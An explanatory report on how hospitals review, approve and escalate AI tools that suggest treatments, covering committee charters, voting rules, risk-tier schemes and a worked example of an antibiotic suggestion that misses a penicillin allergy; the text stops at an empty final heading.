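# Committee review and escalation of high-risk AI treatment suggestions in hospitals

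## What is reviewed, and before which decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives hospital staff information or advice while they decide on a patient's care. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which of these products it regulates as medical devices, lists alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, diagnostic support and order sets (bundles of standard orders for one condition). Much of this software follows fixed rules. For example, a warning appears if somebody orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy. Developers of AI tools instead fit a statistical model to past patient records, or adapt a language model, and the software then produces a risk score, a ranked list or a written recommendation without a hand-written rule for the patient's case.

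In 2024, 71% of American acute-care hospitals used predictive AI inside the electronic health record, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey report from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology. About 45% of those hospitals used it to recommend treatments, roughly half the share that used it to predict how inpatients would fare.

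A treatment suggestion is an output that proposes starting, changing, stopping or withholding a treatment for one patient. The patient record holds some facts in coded fields (laboratory results, current drugs, allergies) and others only in typed notes or scanned letters. An event such as an admission or a new test result triggers the software to collect the fields it needs and pass them to the model. The model returns a score or a ranking, which ordinary software turns into one drug, a list of options, or an order form with the dose already filled in. A clinician accepts, alters or dismisses the suggestion. Accepting it creates an order, which a pharmacist usually checks and a nurse carries out.

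Mistakes can enter at every step. Those in the record are hard to spot because the screen shows the name of a drug but doesn't show when a field in the record is empty. FDA therefore recommends that the software show clinicians which input values were missing, corrupted or unexpected.

### Tool release and output release

A hospital makes two separate decisions about an AI tool that suggests treatments. The first, tool release, is whether staff may use the tool in patient care. It covers a stated version and a stated use, so a new version or a new group of patients needs a new decision. An AI governance committee, the standing hospital body that also oversees tools in use, usually makes this decision. The second, output release, is whether staff may act on a particular treatment suggestion or show it to the patient. This usually falls to one clinician, who gives sign-off, a recorded acceptance,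 change or rejection of the suggestion before anyone acts on it.

A hypothetical example shows why neither decision can replace the other. A tool makes 200 antibiotic suggestions a day in one hospital, and 4% of them, or 8 a day, would be unsafe if a clinician followed them. The committee can look at the 4% error rate and ask whether doctors do better without the tool, or whether the errors fall mainly on patients with poor kidney function, but it cannot know which 8 of tomorrow's 200 suggestions will be unsafe. The doctor sees one patient's chart at a time, not the overall rate. A doctor who receives 20 suggestions a day gets an unsafe one slightly less than once a day on average (20 × 0.04 = 0.8), and may well think each one is an isolated mistake.

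The committee can estimate the rate in advance by running the tool silently, on live patient data but with its outputs hidden from the treating staff. In the invented example, ten days of silent running would yield 2,000 suggestions, about 80 of them unsafe. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent deployment and notes that it cannot establish whether care improves once staff act on the outputs. Because no doctor would see the 80 unsafe suggestions, the committee also could not learn how many of them doctors would catch.

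How many they would miss depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to rejecting it. The FDA's definition is wider and includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Sign-off cannot catch that kind of error, because if the tool makes no suggestion for a patient who needs an antibiotic, there is nothing to accept or reject. Only someone who measures the tool against all patients, treated and untreated, will find these omissions.

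### Who decides in practice

Usually, a committee approves an AI tool and individual clinicians approve its outputs. Panels, which are groups of clinicians, such as tumour boards, that decide individual patients' treatment, review a single output only when the decision can wait. The evidence for this is uneven.

In ONC's survey, 66% of the hospitals using predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it, the most common answer. 60% named department leaders and 56% a clinical decision support committee. Since 74% named more than one body, a dedicated committee usually shares this responsibility. A body accountable for evaluating a model may not have the power to refuse it.

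Some committees clearly have the power to reject a vendor. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the 25-member governance committee of CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, turned away the vendor of an AI scribe (software that drafts clinical notes from a conversation) because the vendor could not meet its patient data requirements. The objection was about data, not clinical safety, so the case is better evidence of the committee's authority than of its clinical scrutiny.

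Hospitals differ in who decides whether to use an AI tool. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital where the medical direction collectively authorised a language-model tool for live use and clinicians remained free to ignore it. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, an internal task force issues a risk assessment and recommendations but respects clinicians' authority to choose the products that suit their patients, according to its chief medical information officer in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the hospital accreditor Joint Commission and the industry group Coalition for Health AI, calls for a formal governance structure but does not require a standalone team. The surgical white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment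 of AI systems for surgery* goes further, recommending a committee at every institution, with patients among its members.

A more serious exception is a tool that doctors use without the hospital having released it. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of doctors who look after inpatients, reports that AI tools are widely used without institutional oversight. A doctor who consults such a tool is the only check on it, and has no error rate from their own hospital to judge it by.

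Hospital informatics chiefs describe a single clinician releasing the AI's output. The chief medical information officer at WakeMed in North Carolina told Becker's that every AI tool so far has had "a human between the AI and the patient". His counterpart at Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles wants confirmation that clinicians can accept, reject or modify what a tool suggests. These are descriptions of policy from the people who run the programmes, not audits of how clinicians use the tools when they are busy.

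In some workflows, the AI tool also acts before any clinician reviews its output. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish "human-in-the-loop" use, where a person reviews the output and decides how to use it, from "human-on-the-loop" use, where the tool starts an action and staff check afterwards. They cite a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, likewise treat human review as a common safeguard that not every output may need. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a paper on the EU's AI law, argues for oversight in proportion to possible harm, with human review for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions.

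In these arrangements, the people who release the tool also release in advance every output that stays within set limits, and only the rest go to a clinician. If the limits are wrong, outputs that a clinician should have checked go straight to patients, which is a good reason to reserve these arrangements for actions that staff can easily reverse.

The argument that panels cannot review every suggestion before treatment is based on timetables rather than survey data. A tumour board typically meets once a week, and a chemotherapy plan can often wait for the meeting, but an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis cannot. Volume is also an obstacle, since the example tool's hypothetical 200 suggestions a day would take a panel ten hours to review at three minutes each.

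### What makes a suggestion high-risk

Clinicians judge the risk of a suggestion by how severe and reversible the harm would be if it were wrong, and by how much time staff would have to correct the error. An unnecessary extra day of an antibiotic does most patients little harm, and staff can stop the drug. Penicillin can kill a severely allergic patient within minutes. A drug that fails to cover the organism in a bloodstream infection falls between these cases. Nothing happens at first, then the patient worsens over hours, and the laboratory result that would show the mistake may take a day or more. Advice to withhold an antibiotic can be as dangerous as advice to give the wrong one.

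The time available before a decision determines whether review is possible. FDA reasons that automation bias grows in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. FDA's slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) give two examples that differ only in urgency. Software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway is not subject to active enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after trauma remains under FDA oversight.

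For review after a decision, the useful question is whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them, which Poursoltan and colleagues ask about workflows with late review. The time available for review before a decision can differ greatly from the time available to correct it afterwards. A suggestion to remove an organ in a planned operation leaves weeks for review, but the removal can't be reversed. A first antibiotic for suspected sepsis leaves only minutes for review, but the team can often change the drug the next day. A panel therefore suits the planned operation, while the antibiotic needs a quick check before it is given and a scheduled second review.

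FDA left open when a decision counts as "time critical", according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A legal commentary in the National Law Review says the phrase could cover many health care contexts. A hospital that wants its staff to treat urgent suggestions differently therefore has to set its own limits, in minutes or hours.

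Hospital policies summarise such judgements as a risk tier, a class based on the harm a tool could do. The tier determines how strictly the hospital reviews the tool. Parkview Health in Indiana, one of the health systems in the Becker's article, sorts tools into high, medium and low risk and most rigorously validates high-risk tools that influence diagnosis or treatment.

The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" in a different sense, as a legal category of AI systems that carries duties. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, explains that one duty of healthcare facilities is to designate qualified staff who supervise each high-risk system and have the authority to switch it off.

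A tool can rank high in a hospital's policy but get little scrutiny from a regulator. FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the agency's other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. Parkview's scheme would presumably put that software in the top tier because it influences treatment. Such a product may reach the hospital without conformity assessment (the procedure that shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements) or its American counterpart. The review at tool release could then be the first by anyone other than the vendor.

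### One suggestion, from record to bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia. A letter from her family doctor, scanned into her record two years ago, mentions a severe reaction to penicillin, but nobody copied the reaction into the allergy field, which is blank. The example tool reads the field but not the letter, so it suggests amoxicillin, a penicillin. This is one of the day's 8 unsafe suggestions. Both the patient and the figures are invented.

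| Point | Who could stop it | What stopping it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Tool release | AI governance committee | A condition that the tool makes no suggestion while the allergy field is blank |
| Admission | Nurse or doctor taking the history | Asking about allergies and filling in the field |
| Display | Staff who configure the screen | A notice beside the drug name that the allergy status is unknown |
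| Sign-off | Treating doctor | Asking the patient, or opening the letter, before accepting |
| Order entry | Nobody; an automatic allergy alert runs here | The alert reads the same blank field and does not fire |
| Dispensing | Pharmacist | Querying an order that has no allergy status |
| Bedside | Nurse, or the patient herself | One more question before the first dose |
| After the first dose | Ward team | Treating the reaction and stopping the course; the dose itself is past recall |

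The eight points are not eight independent checks, because the tool and the allergy alert depend on the same field. An omission there both produces the bad suggestion and prevents the alert. A doctor who glances at the field and sees no allergy adds no protection either. The checks that help use another source, the patient or the letter. Output release happens at sign-off, so the pharmacist and the nurse then examine an order rather than a suggestion. They may not know that software proposed the drug, and Joyce and colleagues warn that patchy awareness of AI tools among users can lead staff to under-report safety events or attribute them to the wrong cause.

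Suppose the pharmacist does query the order. The patient remembers only a childhood rash, but the letter describes a more serious reaction, so the pharmacist asks an infectious-disease specialist to decide. This is case escalation, which means passing one doubtful treatment suggestion to a more senior or more specialised reviewer. It protects this patient but doesn't change the tool, which could make the same error the next time the field is blank. Tool escalation means passing a suspected fault in a tool to people who can restrict, pause or withdraw the tool.

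The pharmacist's query should lead to both, even though no harm occurred. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI say hospitals should record unsafe recommendations as they do other patient safety events. Joyce and colleagues note that near misses often outnumber cases of harm and so give a hospital more chances to find a weakness. If staff caught 7 of the 8 invented unsafe suggestions each day and reported none of them, the committee would hear about the eighth at most.

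## Setting up the committee and its powers

A report like the pharmacist's can change something only if it reaches people who can restrict the tool. A hospital gives a committee that authority through a charter, which sets the committee's members, voting rules and place in the organisation. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, which governs the AI committee of the University of Michigan's health system, is detailed enough to examine one choice at a time.

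### Michigan Medicine's charter

The sponsor of an AI tool should seek the committee's endorsement before asking for IT resources or putting the tool into a clinical workflow. The co-chairs first meet the sponsor, check whether the hospital or one of its vendors already has something similar, and confirm that clean data exist for testing. They then present their findings, and the committee votes. The right-hand column below applies each rule to the example tool.

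| Choice | Rule in the charter | Effect on the example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Voting seats | Nine units: physician, nursing, pathology and radiology informatics, the chief medical office, innovation, ethics, IT, and quality | Infectious-disease doctors have no seat, though the committee can call in experts |
| Seats without a vote | Pharmacy and research, among others; compliance, legal counsel and patient experience come as guests | A pharmacist can object but cannot block |
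| Quorum | Six of the nine voting units | Nursing, ethics and quality could all be absent |
| Vote | Every voting member present must agree | One objection holds the tool back |
| Meetings | Monthly, for 90 minutes, with extra ones possible | A deferred request will usually wait a month |
| Outcomes | Endorse or defer | The sponsor can bring the request back |
| Body above | An IT operations committee, for money and resources | The next committee up is an IT body, even if the dispute is about patient safety |

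The quorum counts units rather than people, so the four doctors who represent physician informatics can't make up for absent departments. But any six units form a quorum, and pharmacy has no vote of its own (one of its two representatives also holds the innovation office's voting seat). That is a weakness when the committee reviews a tool that recommends drugs. *Implementing health AI* (Henry, 2025), an American Medical Association news article, lists pharmacy among the departments that an AI working group should represent. A hospital's charter could make votes on treatment tools valid only if pharmacy takes part.

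### What unanimity gains and costs

Requiring a unanimous vote is useful when only one specialty is likely to notice a fault. A nurse may know that her ward often enters patients' weights late, which would make any dose the tool calculates from them unreliable. Under majority rule, eight colleagues who had never seen the problem could outvote her.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool has a serious fault, all nine units attend with one vote each, and each unit has a 30% chance of recognising the fault, independently of the others. At least one unit will recognise it 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), and one is enough under unanimity. At least five, the number needed for a majority, will recognise it only about 10% of the time. The real gap is smaller, because a member who sees a fault will explain it and persuade some of the others.

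The same arithmetic also makes good tools harder to approve. If each unit has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound tool, all nine will agree only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). With six units present, that figure rises to 74%, but the chance that somebody spots the serious fault in the bad tool falls from 96% to 88%. Low attendance therefore makes both good and bad tools easier to approve. A sponsor who expects one department to object would gain an advantage by presenting when that department is absent. Letting absent units object in writing before the meeting would remove most of this advantage.

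Requiring unanimity can also discourage dissent. A member with moderate doubts might vote against a tool if theirs were one of nine votes, but hesitate to be the single person who stops a colleague's project. The option to defer helps because the committee can ask the sponsor for more evidence without condemning the proposal, but it also means a poor proposal may never be finally rejected.

### Power to block or only to advise

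Health systems differ in how much power they give the group that reviews AI tools. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on a working group of six American health systems and interviews with others. Some of these systems let the governance group only make recommendations, while others let it veto a tool. In some, whoever paid for the tool made the final decision; in others, the review group or senior executives did. If executives still want a tool after a negative recommendation, they can ask the group to work out safeguards with the developer or the tool's internal owner.

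Michigan's committee formally issues recommendations, but the IT department looks to it for guidance before committing staff and money, so its power falls somewhere between advice and veto. A department can hardly bypass the committee for a tool that has to read the patient record, but it could do so by paying for a web-based product itself, if the product needs no help from IT. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a paper by surgeons, argues that when departments choose AI products separately, nobody sees the risk across the whole institution.

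CommonSpirit's committee, which turned away the scribe vendor, can reject proposed uses of AI. It has rejected 17 so far, according to the American Hospital Association, while the health system's dashboard tracks 260 active AI tools.

An advisory committee can still be effective if anyone who overrules it must do so in writing, under their own name, with a copy to the hospital's board. The worst arrangement is probably a charter that doesn't specify who has the final say. The hospital then has to settle that question during a dispute, perhaps after a department has signed the contract.

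### The pharmacy committee as a model

Most hospitals already have a pharmacy and therapeutics committee that makes similar decisions about drugs. Its members, mainly doctors and pharmacists, decide which medicines the hospital keeps on its approved list and under what conditions. The committee usually reports to medical staff leaders, so disagreements about safety go up to clinicians. Michigan's AI committee reports to an IT committee, which is better placed to judge cost and integration than to judge whether tired doctors will notice a bad suggestion.

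The drug committee's most useful practice is approving drugs with restrictions. It may, for example, reserve a powerful antibiotic for patients who have seen an infectious-disease specialist. An AI governance committee could likewise release the example tool only for adults with normal kidney function and block its suggestions when the allergy field is blank.

An AI governance committee has to arrange its own tests of a tool and repeat them, which a drug committee rarely does. A new drug normally arrives with clinical trials, and the tablet the hospital buys next year will be the same as this year's. Software changes with each update, and its accuracy depends on how local staff fill in the patient record. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI note in their 2025 guidance that AI tools may not undergo consistent external review, especially in the hospital that uses them. For a tool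 that recommends medicines, a hospital could ask the drug committee to approve the clinical rules and the AI committee to approve the software.

### One committee, several, or an existing one

Johns Hopkins Medicine divides the work by subject. Peairs (2025), in *AI and Governance*, describes a 21-member oversight council with three subcouncils below it, for clinical tools (22 members), operations (22) and imaging (17). A sponsor answers six questions, including what problem the tool solves, how the sponsor will measure its effectiveness and what new risks it brings. The subcouncil then advances the proposal, disapproves it, or tables it until the sponsor supplies corrections or more information. It often asks for a pilot and reviews the proposal again afterwards. Hopkins decides separately whether to pilot a tool and whether to deploy it widely.

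This arrangement lets specialists review the tools in their own field, so radiologists review the mammography software and finance staff don't have to. The three subcouncils can also review tools at the same time. However, some tools will fall under more than one subcouncil. If software reads a scan and proposes a treatment, for example, the imaging and clinical care subcouncils might each assume that the other has checked how it gets from the scan to the treatment.

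The University of Wisconsin's health system arrived at a different division by trial and error. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the system began with a separate working group for each tool. The groups had the right expertise and moved quickly, but nobody had an overview of all the models or kept the standards consistent. The health system then added a central committee as the single entry point. This committee sets the principles and commissions a sub-committee for each application, which keeps monitoring the tool after release. By 2022 the structure had covered nine applications, with ten deployments, two retirements and one tool stopped before it reached patients. A sub-committee for each tool is manageable with nine applications but would not be with CommonSpirit's 260.

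Other systems have avoided a standalone committee. An executive at Yale New Haven Health told HealthLeaders that about 15% of its digital health applications openly used AI and that the share could reach 60% within a year. The system therefore chose to strengthen its existing digital health governance, with an advisory committee on AI implementation, instead of running two structures. If most hospital software comes to contain AI, a separate AI committee would have to review most of it. At a rural hospital described in a sponsored article from the American Hospital Association, doctors asked whether patients had to consent to an AI scribe. The question went to the hospital's ethics committee, which recommended asking for their consent.

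A quality committee is another candidate, since it already handles incident reports and is responsible for patient safety, but it may have nobody who can question a vendor about test data. Parker and colleagues found that hospitals which added AI to existing governance gave the reviewers extra training, and they suggest that such hospitals may also need to add a technical expert. University of Technology Sydney's *Designing AI governance structures*, which is not specific to health care, describes many organisations starting with a dedicated body to build skill and planning to merge it into ordinary governance later. That order seems sensible for hospitals, at least while few members of existing committees know what to ask.

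### Why those who deploy a tool should not approve it

Joyce and colleagues recommend two teams for each tool. The deployment team includes a "business owner", who knows the clinical workflow and usually wants the tool, and a "technology owner", who understands the software and may have built it. A separate governance team oversees the deployment team and should share no members with it "if possible".

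The reason is partly self-interest. A doctor who has spent a year bringing in a sepsis tool has tied their reputation to it and will tend to interpret ambiguous results in its favor. Another reason is that the deployment team prepares the evidence for release and usually sees the first complaints afterwards. If the same people also decide on release, nobody at the hospital has the job of asking for results they left out.

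Separating the people who approve AI projects from those who carry them out slows decisions. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charters of its existing board committees, and its cross-functional teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own fields. It aims to take 30 days from idea to decision. Under this arrangement, the team that approves a project also has to make it work, so an independent check would have to come from the board committee above it.

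Few people know enough about AI, so even large institutions find it hard to avoid some overlap between the people who review tools and those who propose, build or run them. Peairs, who co-chairs the Johns Hopkins council, has also helped to develop and pilot generative AI tools there. At Michigan, the IT department has a vote on the committee and would install whatever the committee endorses, and the committee's charter has no rule on recusal. A short clause would deal with much of this by letting anyone who proposed, built or will run a tool answer questions about it, but requiring them to leave before the vote and not counting them towards the quorum.

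### What the national guidance asks

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) call for a formal structure with a designated leader who has suitable technical expertise, ideally in AI. They suggest drawing members from executive leadership, compliance, IT, incident reporting, clinical practice, cybersecurity and the groups affected by the tools, including patients. They also want the hospital's board to receive regular updates on how staff use AI and the results. The guidance sets no quorum, voting rule or veto, so a hospital could comply even if its committee had no power to refuse anything.

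CHAI (2026) followed in May with a set of eight governance playbooks, one of which covers organisational structure. More than 150 people contributed to the playbooks, which also informed a voluntary Joint Commission certification. The first steps in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centres in New York, are to appoint a governance lead, form a cross-functional committee, create a formal intake process, and define escalation and override paths. The last step presumably means deciding who can escalate a contested decision and who can reverse it. Each organisation decides this for itself. Joyce and colleagues are more direct in asking every hospital to state who is accountable for final safety decisions on each tool, which they say is often unclear in practice.

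The membership lists have become more specific. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who worked on the playbooks, says contributors made sure the text named nurses explicitly, because otherwise nobody could assume they would be included. Patients are harder to include. The health systems that Parker and colleagues consulted reported legal and logistical obstacles to showing outsiders the full review. Some asked an existing patient committee instead, or brought in ethicists who knew patients' opinions.

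### How many hospitals have such a body

The best first-hand figure is still from ONC's survey, in which 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, about 47% of all hospitals had both the AI and such a group (0.71 × 0.66). The share of all hospitals with a committee could be higher, because some without predictive AI may have one too.

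*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports a higher figure, that 84% of American health systems had some form of AI steering committee in a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and the company Censinet. Only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. These figures are second-hand and cover health systems, each of which may own one hospital or many. By contrast, CHAI's presentation puts the share of health systems with "formal AI governance frameworks" below 30%, without citing a source.

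The figures differ partly because a steering committee is much easier to set up than a working framework. The low inventory figure suggests that many committees can't list the tools they are supposed to oversee, although some may keep a list by hand. The ONC figure also predates a change in the kinds of AI hospitals use. By 2025, 77% of American hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Committees whose experience is in reviewing risk scores now have to judge software that writes free text.

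### Capacity and the cost to small hospitals

Michigan's committee meets twelve times a year for 90 minutes, a total of 18 hours. At 20 minutes a request, it can consider 54 requests a year. It normally reviews each new tool twice, once before and once after six months of silent running, so it has time for 27 new tools. If it set aside six of its 18 hours for tools already in use, it could review 18 new ones.

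Reviewing tools already in use takes more time every year. Reviewing each of CommonSpirit's 260 tools for 20 minutes a year would take about 87 hours, nearly five times Michigan's whole allowance. Large hospital systems therefore have to delegate. TechTarget describes one whose main committee meets quarterly while the committees below it meet as often as once a week. Committees can also save time by holding full votes only on tools in the highest risk tier, which would include the example tool, and letting one reviewer clear the rest.

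A small hospital may struggle to find the staff time for this committee. Nine voting members at 18 hours each spend 162 hours a year in meetings, before anyone reads a document or analyses any data. A hospital with a few dozen beds may not have nine departments to draw members from. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff for AI governance. Parker and colleagues found the work resource-intensive everywhere, and were told that it can't keep relying on volunteers. Some of the health systems they spoke to had teams of one to three people. These teams sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, IT integration, privacy and legal compliance, and checked local performance only through informal pilots or after the tool was in use. A hospital that took this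 approach with a tool that recommends treatment would be relying on the vendor's figures when it began using the tool on patients.

Part of the answer is that a hospital with fewer tools has less to review. Even if each tool takes two meeting slots, a hospital that considers four tools a year needs 160 minutes of meeting time, which an existing committee can fit in. Liao and colleagues concede that they could hardly have justified a central committee before they had several tools to oversee. Templates also save drafting time. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) accompanies a policy that hospitals of any size can adapt and addresses rural hospitals directly.

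Hospitals can share much of the preparation, which is the expensive part. Essentia Health, whose territory is 85% rural, relies on one multidisciplinary committee within its IT structure, one of its leaders said in an American Hospital Association (2026) discussion sponsored by Microsoft. CHAI advises health centres to explore shared services with their peers. A shared team can examine a vendor's test results, contract terms and security once for twenty hospitals.

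An off-site committee can't know whether a hospital's nurses fill in the allergy field, or whether a pharmacist is on duty at three in the morning. Each hospital still has to check those things before it releases a treatment tool, and it needs a named person on site with the authority to switch the tool off. A hospital that can't do both would do better to decline the tool.

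## Grading the risk of a tool

A committee that meets for 18 hours a year doesn't have time to examine appointment-reminder software as closely as a tool that recommends antibiotics. Hospitals therefore sort AI tools into risk tiers early, usually using a form the sponsor fills in, and spend most of their review time on the upper tiers.

### What a tier sets in motion

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure designed for Advocate Health, a large American health system. The clinical leader responsible for a tool states its intended use, expected benefits, evidence and risks, including the worst case. Reviewers with data science training use a short checklist to identify low-risk tools and give the rest a longer review covering validation, fairness, usefulness and legal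 compliance. They can also escalate a tool to a multidisciplinary body with the authority to act. A hospital can therefore use fast approval, specialist review or the full committee. The example tool would not qualify for fast approval, because its clinical leader would have to name a fatal allergic reaction as the worst case.

UC Davis Health in California usually sent clinical tools for specialist review. Its committee had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, according to *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E.* by Williams, Callcut and colleagues. The committee sent 11 of the 14 to the health system's data scientists and biostatisticians for further examination.

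The tier can also determine what the vendor has to show. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes a draft set of 57 yes/no statements for vendors, condensed from more than 800 questions that health systems already ask. Sixteen apply to every vendor, and the tier determines which of the other 41 apply. CHAI has not yet piloted the set. If hospitals adopt it, grading a tool too low will reduce the number of statements its vendor must answer as well as the length of the committee's meeting.

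### CHAI's low, medium and high ratings

CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool is a list of "modifiers", features that make an AI product more or less risky. Reviewers rate each one low, medium or high. Version 2 has eleven modifiers for patient safety and a separate list for data and technology. The table applies the patient-safety list to the example tool. It assumes for illustration that a vendor supplies the tool, general adult wards use it, and a doctor must sign off every suggestion. In its July presentation, CHAI defines the three levels for "distance from the patient", "human in the loop" and "data transparency". The other ratings in the table are based on the ordinary meaning of each modifier's name.

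| Modifier | Rating | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from patient | High | A professional uses the output as part of a clinical judgement |
| Human in the loop | Low | An expert always reviews the output before anyone acts; optional review would make it medium |
| Consequences of failure | High | The wrong drug can kill an allergic patient |
| Vulnerability of patients | Medium | Adult inpatients; a transplant ward would make it high |
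| Difficulty of monitoring | Medium | Staff can audit suggestions, but an omitted suggestion leaves nothing to audit |
| Data transparency | Medium | The vendor shares some detail about its training data; sharing none would make it high |
| Clinical level of care | Medium | General wards; intensive care would make it high |
| Time to intervention | High | An allergic reaction leaves staff minutes |
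| Breadth of potential harm | Medium | 200 suggestions a day, but in one hospital |
| Error propagation | Medium | An accepted suggestion becomes an order, which a pharmacist still checks |
| Population sensitivity | Medium | Errors may fall mainly on patients with poor kidney function |

The result is three high ratings, seven medium and one low. A further rule is needed to turn these ratings into a tier, and CHAI leaves much of that rule to the hospital. CHAI (2026) said when it announced version 3 in September that the tool assumes no fixed level of risk and that organisations should consider their own tolerance for each modifier. Heldenberg (2026), in *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers*, reports that version 3 produces no total score and that a single high rating should prompt a deeper review. He runs a company that sells AI interpreting to hospitals,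 so this is a vendor's account of the tool.

If one high rating is enough, distance from the patient alone decides the result for every tool that makes treatment suggestions, and the other ten ratings only help reviewers decide where to look. Requiring more high ratings makes the result less stable. Suppose a hospital sends a tool to the full committee when at least four modifiers are high, and to specialist review when one to three are. The example tool has three high ratings, so it goes to the specialists. Extending it to intensive care would add a fourth and send it to the committee. A reviewer might instead rate the original tool's time to intervention as medium, because most wrong antibiotics cause harm over hours, which would leave it with only two high ratings.

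Data transparency differs from the other modifiers in that it reflects how closely the hospital can examine a tool. CHAI rates it low if the hospital has complete access to the training data, as it might for a tool built in-house. Two tools with the same error rate can therefore get different ratings.

### A single score from three dimensions

Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, propose a scheme that ends in one number. An oversight committee in a hospital or a national health agency gives the tool three scores, each between 0 and 1:

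- **Clinical Impact (CI)** is the tool's direct effect on decisions about care, from administrative tasks at the bottom to life-critical interventions at the top.
- **Data Sensitivity (DS)** reflects the type and amount of identifiable patient information the tool processes. The scheme adapts the Caldicott Principles, British rules for handling confidential patient data.
- **Operational Dependency (OD)** is how far critical hospital systems rely on the tool, from a standalone product to one built into the whole network.

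The risk score is the length of the line from the origin to the point with those three coordinates:

R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

| Tier | Range of R | Example given by Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | Below 0.2 | Automated appointment reminders |
| 1, low | 0.2 to below 0.4 | Medical transcription |
| 2, moderate | 0.4 to below 0.6 | AI-assisted radiology screening |
| 3, high | 0.6 to below 0.8 | Prediction of deterioration in intensive care |
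| 4, critical | 0.8 and above | Robotic surgical assistants, AI-driven sepsis intervention |

For the example tool, suppose the committee sets CI at 0.7, because a wrong antibiotic can kill but usually doesn't. It sets DS at 0.5, because the tool reads coded diagnoses and results but no letters, and OD at 0.3, because doctors can easily prescribe without it. The squares are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which add up to 0.83. The square root is 0.91, so the tool is in Tier 4.

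The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | CI | DS | OD | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as above | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 4 |
| A second committee scores everything 0.1 lower | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| The tool has no effect on care at all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Scores as above, with R rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 2 |

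Kumar and colleagues call R a "normalized" distance, which normally means it runs from 0 to 1. Their printed formula has no division, so R can reach √3, or about 1.73. Dividing by √3 moves the example tool down two tiers, to the same tier as radiology screening. A hospital that adopts the scheme has to decide which version to use before it grades anything.

Without the division, the top tier is very large. A tool that scores 0.47 on all three dimensions, slightly below the middle of each scale, has an R of 0.81 and counts as critical. If every combination of scores were equally likely, 73% of them would fall in Tier 4. Tier 0 is almost empty because any score of 0.2 or more puts a tool in a higher tier. Appointment reminders use names, phone numbers and the name of the clinic, so a committee could easily score their data sensitivity at 0.5, which alone would move them from Tier 0 to Tier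 2.

A tool's score can also put it in a different tier from the one whose description it fits. Kumar and colleagues describe Tier 4 as software that makes decisions autonomously or semi-autonomously, and Tier 3 as tools that directly affect how staff manage patients. The example tool only makes suggestions, so it fits the description of Tier 3, but its score puts it in Tier 4. One passage in the paper associates scores of 0.8 and above with both tiers.

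A more basic weakness is that the formula treats the three dimensions as interchangeable. A tool that scores 0.9 on clinical impact and 0.1 on the other two dimensions has an R of 0.91, and so does a tool that scores 0.9 on data sensitivity and 0.1 on the others. The committee needs clinicians to examine the first and privacy specialists to examine the second, but R doesn't distinguish the two tools, whereas CHAI's separate ratings do.

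A tool's tier determines the duties attached to it. Kumar and colleagues want Tier 3 and 4 tools retrained every six months on diverse data to keep them fair, although they also suggest adjusting the interval to how much a tool's performance drifts. Developers of these tools might report every quarter, and developers of lower-tier tools once or twice a year. A Tier 4 tool must also show how its output would change if the patient's details were different. A hospital that buys its software usually can't retrain it, so it would have to write most of these duties into the contract.

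### Whether anyone has tested the schemes

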